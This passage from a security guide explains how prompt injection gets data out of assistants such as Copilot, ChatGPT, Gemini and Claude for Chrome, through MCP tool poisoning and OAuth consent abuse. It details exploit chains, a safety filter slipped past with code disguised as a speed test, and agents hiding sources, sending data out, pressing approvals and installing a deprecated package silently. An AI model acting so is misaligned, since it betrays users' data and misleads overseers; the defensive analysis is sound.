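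3. The filter had the same gap for images, which a browser loads by itself.
4. A content security policy then blocked the image. This is a list that a web page gives the browser, naming the servers from which it may load material. Microsoft's list covered whole families of its own addresses, and one Teams service on it would fetch any address passed to it. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker.
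5. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer. The email asked its reader, supposedly for compliance reasons, never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

The content security policy worked as designed. It checks which server the browser contacts but cannot control what that server does next. Aim Labs had earlier found a SharePoint service that could relay requests in the same way, though the victim would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

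Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025, after nearly five months. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia believes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, reports that Microsoft first tried and failed to block the attack's pathways app by app, and that engineers found more vulnerabilities in May, after a patch was supposedly ready.

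Reddy and Gujral expect strict browser policies, lists of permitted addresses and human approval to stop the theft, and they expect labelling outside text to fail if used alone. They ran no experiments to test these predictions. Copilot already had a browser policy. The stricter one they propose would allow only the few servers the application needs, with no wildcards, and would send any permitted fetch through a proxy the operator controls.

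### Closing one exit leaves the others

Microsoft closed the Teams route, but Copilot's output still reached other services that fetch URLs. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which the security firm Varonis found. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, when a victim clicked a crafted link, Copilot searched for data and wrote it into an image URL. The image loaded while the reply was still appearing on screen. Bing's image search, which the browser policy permitted, then fetched the URL from the attacker's server. Microsoft has fixed this too.

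Six months later, Aim Labs had become Cato AI Labs, and Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, reported three new zero-click routes for data to leave Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes one that again involved Bing. Copilot wrote confidential text into an image address, and Bing fetched it. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* names Teams as an example of a service that can make such a request. It also presents the browser policy as Microsoft's answer to EchoLeak, though Ravia's account shows that the policy was already in place in 2025. The policy controlled only the browser, so it did not stop a Microsoft service from making the request that carried the data out.

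Another ReLeak route needed no browser. Copilot created a file containing the attacker's address, with the stolen text embedded in that address, and saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's background services processed the file and visited the address. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the request could go out after the chat had ended, so closing the window wouldn't have stopped it.

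Customers also have little to inspect when a request comes from a vendor's servers. ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, let a crafted email make the research agent find data in a user's Gmail and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in either the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

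### Sandboxes that were less closed than they looked

Many assistants can write and run short programs, for instance to total the figures in a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever the code does. Three cases from 2026 show what to check before relying on a sandbox with no internet connection to keep data from leaving.

The last ReLeak route (CVE-2026-78501) went through Copilot's sandbox, which Microsoft had documented as blocking outgoing traffic. The sandbox relied on settings that sent programs' traffic to a proxy that would block it, but these gave no protection because code inside the sandbox could delete them. Cato had Copilot remove the settings, and the code then connected directly to the internet.

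Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak from ChatGPT's sandbox. Underhill's *Check Point Research Reveals ChatGPT Data Exfiltration Flaw* (2026) identifies the channel as DNS, the system that turns server names into numerical addresses. A lookup for a name can reach a server run by the name's owner, so code can send data to that server by putting it in the name, even if the sandbox blocks every ordinary web request. OpenAI deployed a full fix on 20 February 2026.

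Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) documents ChatMate, the attack that took the most work. Ori Lahav, a researcher at the data security firm Rubrik, hid instructions behind a white rectangle in a Word document. When a user uploaded the document and asked for help filling it in, Copilot ran the attacker's program. A safety layer would normally have refused code that probes its surroundings, but Lahav compressed the code and presented it as a speed test.

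Inside the sandbox, an ordinary account could edit a start-up script that ran with administrator rights, and Lahav used the script to gain those rights. He still had no internet connection, but the machine hosting the sandbox did, and the sandbox could reach a service on that machine. The service required no password and mishandled file names, which let him write files on the machine and eventually run programs there (CVE-2026-32193).

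At first he thought of this as a way to steal the files a user uploads. Then he realised that the attacker could also use the connection to send questions to Copilot. The sandbox would return each question as the output of a program, which the hidden instructions had told Copilot to treat as its next task. Copilot would search the victim's mail, files and chats and send back the full answer. The attacker could repeat this until the session reached its turn limit. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese report on Rubrik's briefing, says that the victim saw only a harmless reply about the document.

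Microsoft fixed the start-up script in March 2026 and the escape in mid-April. Lahav recorded his demonstration after both fixes, so he had to simulate the connection to the attacker; Rubrik says the rest was real. Azure's barriers between customers held, and he found no way to reach other customers' data from the machine.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is designed on the assumption that some prompt injections will succeed, so it blocks routes by which data could leave. OpenAI launched this optional mode for organisations in February 2026. It extended the mode to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

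With the mode on, ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) explains that no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. A site's owner therefore receives no request whose address they could read. OpenAI also turns off or limits Deep Research, Agent Mode, images in replies, file downloads, live connections to other services, and network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window.

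The mode considerably limits what ChatGPT can do. Search results may be old or missing, and ChatGPT can analyse a data file the user uploads but can't fetch one itself. On personal accounts, it can read data already synced from a connected service but can't make changes there. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) lists features the mode doesn't change, including memory, conversation sharing and the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In managed workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps remain available, so an organisation can allow data to leave by a route that the mode would block for an individual.

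OpenAI acknowledges that an injection can still distort an answer in Lockdown Mode. The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the mode but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. That inference seems fair, given what OpenAI says the mode is for.

Check Point then found a way to send data out of ChatGPT that Lockdown Mode did not block. ChatGPT can show a working preview of a web page it has written. OpenAI confined the preview to restricted frames and intercepted its attempts to open new windows. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that a page could create another frame inside itself, and that this inner frame had its own unmodified function for opening windows. The sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-ups to open without its restrictions,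 so the new window could send data anywhere.

Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that in ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop application, the window opened without a click. The victim only had to chat with a customised version of ChatGPT that the attacker had built and shared. OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible on 18 September 2026, and Check Point confirmed that its technique no longer worked. Lockdown Mode had restricted the features that obviously use the network, but the preview seemed to be for displaying text.

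### Demonstrations and known victims

Researchers found every flaw in this table and reported it to the vendor, and nobody has published evidence of a criminal using one.

| Flaw | Exit | What the victim had to do | Fixed | Reported exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Image, relayed by Teams | Ask a question that retrieved the email | May 2025 | None; Microsoft said no customers were affected |
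| ShadowLeak | Research agent's web visit | Run Deep Research with Gmail connected | August 2025 | No public victim campaign |
| ChatGPT sandbox leak | DNS lookup | Use a malicious prompt or customised ChatGPT | February 2026 | No indication |
| ChatMate | Machine beneath the sandbox | Upload a document | March–April 2026 | None reported |
| SearchLeak | Image, fetched by Bing | Click a link | June 2026 | None reported; shown as a proof of concept |
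| Lockdown Mode bypass | Pop-up from a preview | Chat with a malicious customised ChatGPT | September 2026 | None reported |
| ReLeak | Bing, file processing, sandbox | Make a request that involved the email | September–November 2026 | None known to Cato |

Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than Cato's about ReLeak because Microsoft, unlike an outside researcher, can search the logs of the service that relayed the data. But Ravia reports the statement without saying how Microsoft checked. A customer would have struggled to find out for itself. Reddy and Gujral note that an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

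Severity scores alone aren't enough to judge how worried to be, because ratings of the same flaw can differ. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical under its own system, although the flaw's standard score was 6.5, which is medium.

### Listing and closing the exits at Calder & Finch

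The IT manager can begin by listing everything that handles the model's output, including software that other companies run. For each item, he needs to know which computer makes the request and whether the model can choose any part of the address. The computer matters because the firm's browser policy has no effect on a file scanner in another company's data centre.

| Exit | Who makes the request | How to close it |
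|---|---|---|
| Images in replies | Ruth's browser | Don't render images from addresses the model wrote; permit only the application's own image server |
| Links in replies | Ruth's browser, when she clicks | Allow links only to the firm's own pages; remove the rest |
| Page previews | The browser or desktop application | Turn them off, or block pop-ups and all network access |
| Link previews in mail and chat | The mail or chat service | Disable them for anything the assistant writes |
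| Files saved to the shared drive | The drive's scanner or preview service | Remove outside addresses from the file before saving it |
| Web plugin | The plugin's server | Use cached pages, or a short list of permitted sites |
| Code sandbox, if the vendor adds one | The sandbox or the machine beneath it | Block web traffic and DNS from outside the sandbox; cut off local services it doesn't need |
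| Outgoing mail and invitations | The mail or calendar service | Remove the ability to send, or have Ruth approve the recipient and the text |

Removing a route by which data can leave is safer than filtering it, as the two ways of writing a Markdown link showed. If the firm keeps a list of permitted servers, somebody has to check that none of them will fetch an address on request, because a server that does can pass data to servers that aren't on the list. Showing Ruth the full address before she clicks is a weak substitute, because the address can contain characters her screen doesn't display.

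The IT manager should then test the result by registering a web domain that the firm doesn't use for anything else. He has the assistant produce harmless addresses on that domain, each with a different label, as an image, a link, a page preview, a calendar entry and a saved file of every type it can create. If the assistant has a sandbox, he also runs code there that tries to reach the domain, once with the network settings deleted and once with only a DNS lookup. Any request in the domain's web or DNS logs means that data can leave, and the label shows by which route. He should check the logs for several days, because background services may not request an address immediately, and repeat the test whenever the vendor adds a feature.

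Of the ways data can leave, the web plugin will probably be the hardest for the firm to give up. Ruth uses it to look up contractors she has never dealt with, so a short list of permitted sites would defeat its purpose, and a cached page may show last year's prices. If the firm keeps live browsing, it can turn the plugin off in any session where the assistant has opened outside mail or the landlords' files.

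## How plugins give an attacker more access than intended

The owner of the roofing company wants to know which of his competitors Ruth is meeting this week. He can't see her calendar because he has no account at Calder & Finch. So he sends Ruth an invitation to a site visit, with instructions for her assistant in the description. When Ruth asks what her week looks like, the assistant reads his invitation along with her other events, follows the instructions, and sends him a list of her appointments.

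The assistant becomes a confused deputy, using Ruth's authority for the roofer, and every access check passes. The calendar service receives a request carrying Ruth's access token, confirms that Ruth may read her own calendar, and returns the events. The model wrote that request after reading Ruth's question and the roofer's text in a single sequence, and nothing in the request shows which of the two prompted it.

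Willison warns that builders who combine untrusted text with plugins that act for the user let attackers make those plugins do whatever the attackers want. That seems right, but attackers are limited to what the plugins can do, which builders decide.

### Functions, permissions and autonomy

The assistant needed very little access to answer Ruth's question about her week, but it could also send messages and read every detail of every event, both without asking her. OWASP identifies these excess functions, permissions and autonomy as the causes of excessive agency.

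Developers can fix excess functions by removing them from the plugin or using a version without them. Telling the model not to send mail isn't a fix, because a manipulated model may ignore the instruction. The agent in Kiro, Amazon's AI programming environment, had an especially dangerous extra function that let it edit the file listing its own MCP servers. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) explains that hidden instructions on a web page could make Kiro rewrite that file, which could let an attacker run commands on the computer. An agent that can add to its own list of plugins can get around any limit on what the existing ones do. Amazon fixed this flaw (CVE-2026-10591) in June 2026. In January, it had fixed another flaw, in which the agent copied private data into Kiro's settings and a different feature then sent the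 data out over the network.

The remedy for excess permissions is a narrower credential that gives the same function access to less data. Limiting the assistant to what the user can see, which vendors often present as the safe setting, is safer than using a service account that can read everything, but it can still allow more access than a task requires. For example, Ruth can see the landlords' bank details, but she doesn't need them to find a boiler inspection date.

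To limit excess autonomy, the application can hold certain calls until a person confirms them, but this works only to the extent that people read what they confirm. Removing a function is less convenient for Ruth but doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it makes sense to first remove the functions she can do without, then use confirmation for those she needs.

### What the first plugin store already showed

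Researchers described much of this in 2023, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins from outside developers. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2024) drew up a taxonomy of attacks in which the platform, the plugin and the user could each be the attacker or the victim. They checked it against 268 plugins from OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, reading each plugin's published files and trying the plugins out. They revised the taxonomy when a plugin suggested a new attack or when an attack they had imagined turned out to be infeasible. They found numerous plugins that could potentially carry out attacks in the taxonomy. This shows what the store allowed, but it isn't evidence that those developers were attacking anyone.

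Developers in that store wrote one description of a plugin for users and another for the model, so the two could differ. OpenAI required plugins to ask for confirmation before altering a user's data and had a rule that it would remove plugins that changed. Iqbal and colleagues judged these restrictions insufficient and cited signs that OpenAI didn't fully enforce them.

OWASP's *LLM07*, the 2023 entry on Insecure Plugin Design, focused on what a plugin accepts from the model. In one example, a weather plugin lets the model supply the address of the weather service. An attacker can supply the address of their own server instead, and whatever that server returns goes into the context window. Other plugins accept a fragment of SQL or a single unchecked free-text field. OWASP recommended separate fields with a fixed type and range, such as a date and an event number, because a manipulated model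 can do less with them. It also warned against plugins that treat everything the model sends as the user's own request. The roofer's trick relies on that mistake, and typed fields don't correct it, because a valid date can still come from someone other than the user.

### Legitimate functions, used for the wrong person

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo published an attack on Google's Gemini that closely resembles the roofer's. As The Hacker News describes it, the attacker sends the target a calendar invitation whose description contains instructions in ordinary language. Gemini reads the description only when the target asks a routine question about their schedule. It then summarises the target's meetings for a particular day, writes the summary into a new calendar event and gives the target a harmless answer. Miggo says that in many company calendars the attacker could see the new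 event.

People want a calendar assistant to both read and create events, so a reviewer who considered each function alone would probably have approved both. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) uses the term *parasitic tool chain* for an attack that combines individually legitimate plugins in this way. The stolen data also never had to leave Google Calendar, so a browser policy or an image filter would have had nothing to block.

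Android Authority reports that Google has added protections against the attack, and that SafeBreach researchers had earlier used a calendar invitation to hijack Gemini and help control smart-home devices. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, said the newer method worked despite the changes Google made after that case. Builders shouldn't rely on the latest protections to stop the next variation.

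Other remedies don't require recognising the attack. According to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), Gemini can read an event's title, time, attendees and description. A question about Tuesday's meetings usually needs only the titles and times, and a plugin that returned just those would have left out the field that contained the instructions. A title can also carry instructions, but it gives an attacker less room. If the plugin also makes every new event private, with no guests, only the user can see the meetings copied into it.

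### One plugin's text, another plugin's powers

A plugin can cause harm through its description, even if it never runs. In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* warned that a malicious author could put instructions in the description, a technique it named tool poisoning.

Suppose Calder & Finch adds a free postcode lookup plugin. Its description is now in the context window whenever Ruth uses the assistant, even if she never looks up a postcode, and it could include an instruction to copy all outgoing mail to a certain address. If the model follows that instruction, it sends the copies through the mail plugin, which is not itself malicious. Willison describes a related problem, cross-server tool shadowing, in which a malicious server overrides or intercepts calls meant for a trusted one.

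Users rarely see these descriptions. Reviewers who read them can still miss instructions written in invisible characters or in the notes that explain each input field. *MCPThreatHive* lists both as known hiding places.

The redirecting text can also come from a plugin's output. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated this with the official MCP server for GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code in repositories. The attacker posts an issue (a kind of public bug report) on someone's public repository. When the owner asks an agent to look at the issues there, the attacker's text gets the agent to read the owner's private repositories and publish information from them in a public pull request (a proposed change to the code).

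heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private code because the server works with the user's own account. If the credential had been limited to the public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to publish. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that Invariant regards the problem as architectural, not a bug in the server's code. Developers could avoid it by checking each action, but the researchers suspect that many choose "always allow".

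No fix from GitHub is on record. *Exfil through an approved tool*, a documentation page for the security project Herkos, reports finding no vendor response or CVE number, and says that a user's later report reproducing the attack went stale without an official reply. This page alone is weak evidence that GitHub has not responded or released a fix. But because nothing in the server was broken, it is sensible to assume that the attack remains possible wherever an agent has access to both kinds of repository.

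*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reported an overall attack success rate of 52.8% against agents that used MCP and 26.4% against agents that connected to plugins in other ways. The largest difference was in attacks that spread from one server to another, which succeeded 61.3% of the time with MCP and 19.7% without it. The paper attributes this to MCP's lack of isolation between servers. Attacks through sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the application's model, succeeded 67.2% of the time. The models named in the sampling results were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, so the gap between the two designs is more informative today than the exact rates.

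A much larger test followed in November 2026. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios on every pairing of 18 models with 12 frameworks, the software libraries that developers use to build agents. The plugins really executed, and the researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. The overall attack success rate was 22.9%, but "success" covers quite different outcomes:

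| Strongest evidence of success | Share of the 2,113 successes |
|---|---|
| The model called the attacker's function | 64.9% |
| The attacker's server received a connection | 23.0% |
| A secret verifiably reached the attacker | 12.1% |

Verified theft therefore happened in slightly under 3% of all tests. For a builder, even the first row is a failure, because the model did what the attacker wanted and only the later steps failed.

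Results ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. The researchers also read the code of all twelve frameworks and found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning, so a builder who uses one of them currently depends on the model's own resistance. The 0.4% is encouraging, but it comes from a fixed list of attacks, and defences with similar scores have done far worse against attackers who could adapt.

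### Actions the user never took

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can read pages, press buttons and fill in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. In April 2026 the security firm LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai without checking which program the script belonged to, so another extension could give Claude any instruction. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed and reported it on 27 April. According to CyberScoop, LayerX considered Anthropic's 6 May fix only partial.

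That fix limited outside scripts to nine tasks written by Anthropic, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Manifold Security then found a way to start those tasks. The Hacker News (2026) explains that Claude for Chrome waits for a click on a particular button on claude.ai and reads the task's number from the button. Browsers label each click to show whether it came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check this label. Another extension could use six lines of code to create the button, assign it one of the nine tasks and click it.

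In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. With "Act without asking" switched on, the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 (high severity) in the first case and 9.6 (critical) in the second. The attack worked the same way with Opus, Sonnet and Fable. Manifold classes it as indirect prompt injection, but that label is a slightly odd fit because the prompt is one of Anthropic's own and contains nothing that a detector would flag or a well-trained model would refuse.

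Manifold reported this on 21 May, together with a second weakness. A setting in the address of Claude's side panel could switch off all permission checks, although only the extension could build that address. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and closed them. It said that the ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It treated the second report as informative only, since the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. But Anthropic had marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. The Hacker News unpacked the 7 July version of the extension and found both weaknesses still there. Anthropic had released no patch by 14 July.

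Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, writes that any extension a user installs can do this. In fact, the extension needs permission to run scripts on claude.ai, and an IT manager can check for that permission. Playtech's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome*, a Romanian report, says that Google plans to ban Chrome extensions that manipulate AI assistants. Such a ban would do little about a legitimate extension that an attacker has taken over.

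A related flaw gave attackers access beyond the browser. Dispatch sends tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on the user's computer. *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman's November 2026 report for the security firm Forever Security, found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from any signed-in session on claude.ai. In his test, a script on the page asked Claude to install a software package. When Claude did not immediately comply, the script sent a reassuring message, posing as the user. Claude's requests for approval appeared on the same page, where the script pressed every "Allow" button it found. The package then opened Calculator, a harmless stand-in for any program an attacker might run.

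An approval prompt can't protect the user when the attacker controls the screen that displays it. Weizman concludes more broadly that a signed-in session doesn't show that the user authorised a command. He says two other Claude features allow the same attack, but he reports no test of either.

Anthropic accepted the report as valid and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Anthropic told the researchers it would retire Dispatch, aiming to do so by the end of October. In early November the researchers said the flaw was still exploitable, and according to the help page, existing users on some plans could keep using the feature for now. The researchers knew of no real attacks.

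*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026), a September article for the Cloud Security Alliance, separates bugs, which vendors can patch, from the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch affects. Borah also says that two rounds of patches to Claude in Chrome in 2026 didn't reduce exposure. That goes too far, because the patches limited attackers to nine fixed tasks, when before they could give any instruction. But he is right about the authority, because an extension that could only read the page in front of the user could not have exposed a mailbox, whatever clicks it accepted.

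### Plugin code that changes or goes out of date

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to get the model, or the program around it, to misuse a plugin. If the plugin's own code is hostile, the attacker doesn't need the model, because that code already runs with whatever access the user gave the plugin.

A plugin may become unsafe after it passes review. *MCP-38* (2026) describes a hypothetical calculator plugin that passes review. Six months later, an attacker takes over the maintainer's account and adds instructions to the plugin's description, which the developer who approved the plugin never sees. In another of the paper's scenarios, an attacker buys a trusted server's expired domain name. *MCPThreatHive* notes that MCP has no built-in way to tie an approval to one exact version of a description.

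*MCP-38* recommends that the application store a fingerprint of each approved description, check it at every connection, and ask for a new approval if the description has changed. This doesn't detect changes to the plugin's code that leave the description the same. For code that the firm runs itself, the usual advice is to pin the plugin by naming the exact version to install.

In November 2026 the network security firm Corelight reported that pinning a plugin to one release may not pin the packages it depends on. A plugin usually depends on dozens of packages by other people. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes a server in Corelight's lab whose configuration named one fixed release. Over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of packages, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the one that handles encryption. The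 program that started the server ignored the project's own list of exact package versions and downloaded whatever was current each time it rebuilt the server's environment.

Frequent rebuilding increases the risk because a hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours before somebody removes it, and each new download is another chance to install it. In June 2026, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected MCP-themed packages on Python's public package registry and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. At Corelight, the servers on the administrator's computer had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

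Corelight also looked at 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch packages from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. The sample wasn't random, so the proportion may not hold for all MCP servers, but the problem affects more than one project.

The remedy is to install each server once, from a list that gives the exact version of every package, and to turn off automatic updates. Corelight did this with five servers, started them 457 times over two weeks, and found no changes. But packages frozen this way miss security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the ones the launcher would have fetched that day. Someone therefore has to check frozen servers for known flaws and update them deliberately.

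Glow Labs, in research also published in November 2026, studied deprecated MCP servers, which their maintainers have abandoned. Developers often ask a coding agent to set up a plugin without naming a package, so the agent has to pick one. Glow Labs collected real sessions in which agents installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the name from the model's training data. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* notes that the study covered only sessions with a deprecated server, so the figure doesn't show how often agents install or suggest one.

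The abandoned servers include a set of examples that Anthropic published and the maintainers archived in May 2025. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in them. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make this server start any program on the computer instead, so a developer who approved web browsing has in effect approved that too. The maintainers won't fix the flaw, and no one has reported an attack that uses it.

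Developers and their software have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. One computer can account for many downloads, but the packages are clearly still in use. Warnings may not help much. In one session, an agent looked up a package, received a message that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user. Help Net Security relays advice to look for deprecated servers in existing configurations, replace each with the service owner's server where one exists, and approve only one server per service.

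*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites two earlier surveys that give rough estimates of how many servers are vulnerable. One found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, and the other found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries, or about 1.2%. The surveys covered different problems in different collections, so a buyer can't use either rate to judge how risky a particular plugin is.

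### A permission review at Calder & Finch

The IT manager starts with the function descriptions the application sends to the model, because a vendor's product page may not mention every function. He compares them with a month of logs and removes any function nobody used. He then considers what the roofer could do with each remaining function, alone and together with the others.

| Plugin | Before | After | What Ruth can no longer ask for |
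|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Search, read, send, forward, delete, change forwarding rules | Search and read; save a draft that Ruth sends herself | Sending a reply straight away; clearing out old mail |
| Drive search | Read every file, through a service account | Read files Ruth may open, except the folder of landlords' bank details | Questions about payment details, for which she has to open the file |
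| Calendar | Read all event details; create, change and delete events; invite guests | Read titles and times; create private events without guests | Arranging or moving a meeting with other people; checking who is attending |
| Web | Open any address; fill in forms | Read pages, with the plugin off in sessions that have opened outside mail or landlords' files | Booking a contractor online; checking a contractor's website in the middle of answering their email |

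The assistant can still handle the boiler request by finding the month in the maintenance schedule and the day in the contractor's message, then putting a private event in Ruth's calendar. She will probably most miss having the assistant arrange meetings. If the firm restores that function, the application can require her to confirm the guests and the text of each invitation.

These limits have to be in the plugin's code or in the permissions of the account it uses. If the IT manager has only hidden the calendar plugin's delete function from the model's list, he should check that the plugin refuses the call when the model makes it anyway. He also records each plugin's maintainer, the exact versions of all its packages, a fingerprint of its descriptions, and the name of the person who will look for security fixes.

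With the plugin's access reduced, the roofer can no longer get Ruth's appointments by mail or through a shared event. He can still put text in front of the model, and the model can still write to her calendar, so he could perhaps get it to list the boiler inspection a week after the real date. The IT manager can make that error easier to catch by having the plugin's code, rather than the model, link each new event to the message the date came from.

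## How access tokens and consent screens are abused

When Ruth clicked "Allow" on a consent screen, her assistant's calendar plugin received an access token that lets it read her calendar. An attacker who obtains an access token to her account can call the calendar service himself. He doesn't need to get any text to the model, which may not be running.

### How a plugin gets an access token

Calder & Finch collects rent through an online payments company, which has just opened an MCP server so that customers can ask their assistants about late payments. Ruth wants to connect her assistant to it. Most large services handle such connections with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application, called the client, access to an account without giving it the password. The payments company's authorization server signs Ruth in and issues the access token.

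1. Registration. The assistant gives the authorization server its name, its logo and its redirect address, the web address to which the server should send people back afterwards. The server gives the assistant a client ID.
2. Redirect. When Ruth clicks "Connect", the assistant sends her browser to the authorization server with a request containing the client ID, the redirect address and the access it wants.
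3. Consent. Ruth signs in. The server shows her which application is asking and what it wants, and she clicks "Allow".
4. Code. The server sends her browser to the redirect address with a code attached, which works once and soon expires.
5. Access token. The assistant sends the code straight to the authorization server and receives an access token. It often receives a refresh token too, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking Ruth again.

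An attacker who can exchange the code gets Ruth's access, so OAuth adds a protection called PKCE. The client generates a secret before the redirect, sends a hash of it with the request, and sends the secret itself only when it exchanges the code. Someone who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret. But PKCE doesn't prevent the attack if the attacker's own application made the request, because he already has the secret.

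Scope and audience limit what an access token can do. Its scope is what it permits, such as viewing payments but not refunding them. Its audience is the service that may accept it, so the firm's file store should refuse a token issued for the payments company. Users see only the scope, often described in misleading words. The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026) points out that "Read your mail" covers every message, attachment and shared thread the user can open.

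### When any application can register

OAuth's designers expected developers to register their application with each service it used, so the service would have a record of who was responsible for it. Parecki (2026) explains in *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* that this doesn't suit MCP, because users expect any assistant to work with any server, and a developer can't register in advance with thousands of servers, some of which don't exist yet.

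Dynamic client registration solves the practical problem by letting an application register itself when it first connects. The application needs no credentials and supplies its own name and logo. Parecki objects that the authorization server has no basis for deciding whether to trust the application. An attacker can register a program under the name of Ruth's assistant as easily as the assistant's vendor can.

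Registration alone doesn't give the attacker access to anything, because Ruth still has to approve his application. He needs a second weakness.

### What Salt Labs found

On 1 December 2026, Salt Labs, the research team of the security firm Salt Security, described weaknesses in the AI integrations of a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service (Salt Security, *Salt Labs Research Shows How AI Integrations at Three Major Online Services*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* (2026), all three services let unknown applications register, and each had a different flaw later in the OAuth flow.

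| Flaw | Step it broke | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weak check of the redirect address | Redirect | The service could send the code to the attacker's server |
| Forgeable consent | Consent | The attacker's website could submit the approval itself |
| Reused consent | Consent | The service applied the user's approval of an official AI integration to the attacker's application |

In each case, an attacker could have gained use of the service's MCP integration if a signed-in user clicked one malicious link. Salt said the resources exposed included business files, advertising tools and payment functions. The announcement's term, "account takeover", may be a little strong where an integration exposes only part of an account, but access to payments is still serious.

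Redirect checks commonly fail because they accept any address that resembles the registered one, such as any page on the same site. Comparing the requested and registered addresses character by character fixes this, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who registers his own application and address, since the two addresses would match. In *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, a December 2025 discussion on the OAuth working group's mailing list, Parecki cited an existing security standard that warns that attackers can use correctly registered addresses for phishing.

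When a user clicks "Allow", the browser sends the approval to the service along with a cookie that identifies the user. If the service checks only the cookie, a page on another site can forge consent by making the browser send the same approval. The usual protection is a random value that the service puts in its consent page and expects back with the click. This works because other sites can't read the value. The service also has to stop other sites from displaying the consent page inside their pages, where an attacker could disguise the "Allow" button as something else.

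Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how consent can be reused when an MCP server sits in front of an older service that doesn't allow open registration. The MCP server registers with that service once and uses the same client ID for everybody. When Ruth connects her assistant and approves the access, the older service stores a cookie in her browser recording that she has approved this client ID.

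The attacker then registers his own application with the MCP server and sends Ruth a link. When she clicks it, her browser goes to the older service with the familiar client ID and the cookie, so the service skips the consent screen and returns a code to the MCP server. The MCP server, which doesn't ask Ruth for consent either, then issues its own code and sends it to the address the attacker registered.

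The older service behaves reasonably here, because it has only one client on record and Ruth did approve it. Only the MCP server can distinguish her assistant from the attacker's program, so it must first show her its own consent page with the application's name, the access it wants and the redirect address. It must also store her answer for that application only. Even if the page is correct, an attacker can still write a request that skips it if, before Ruth clicks, the server sets the cookie that marks the request as approved.

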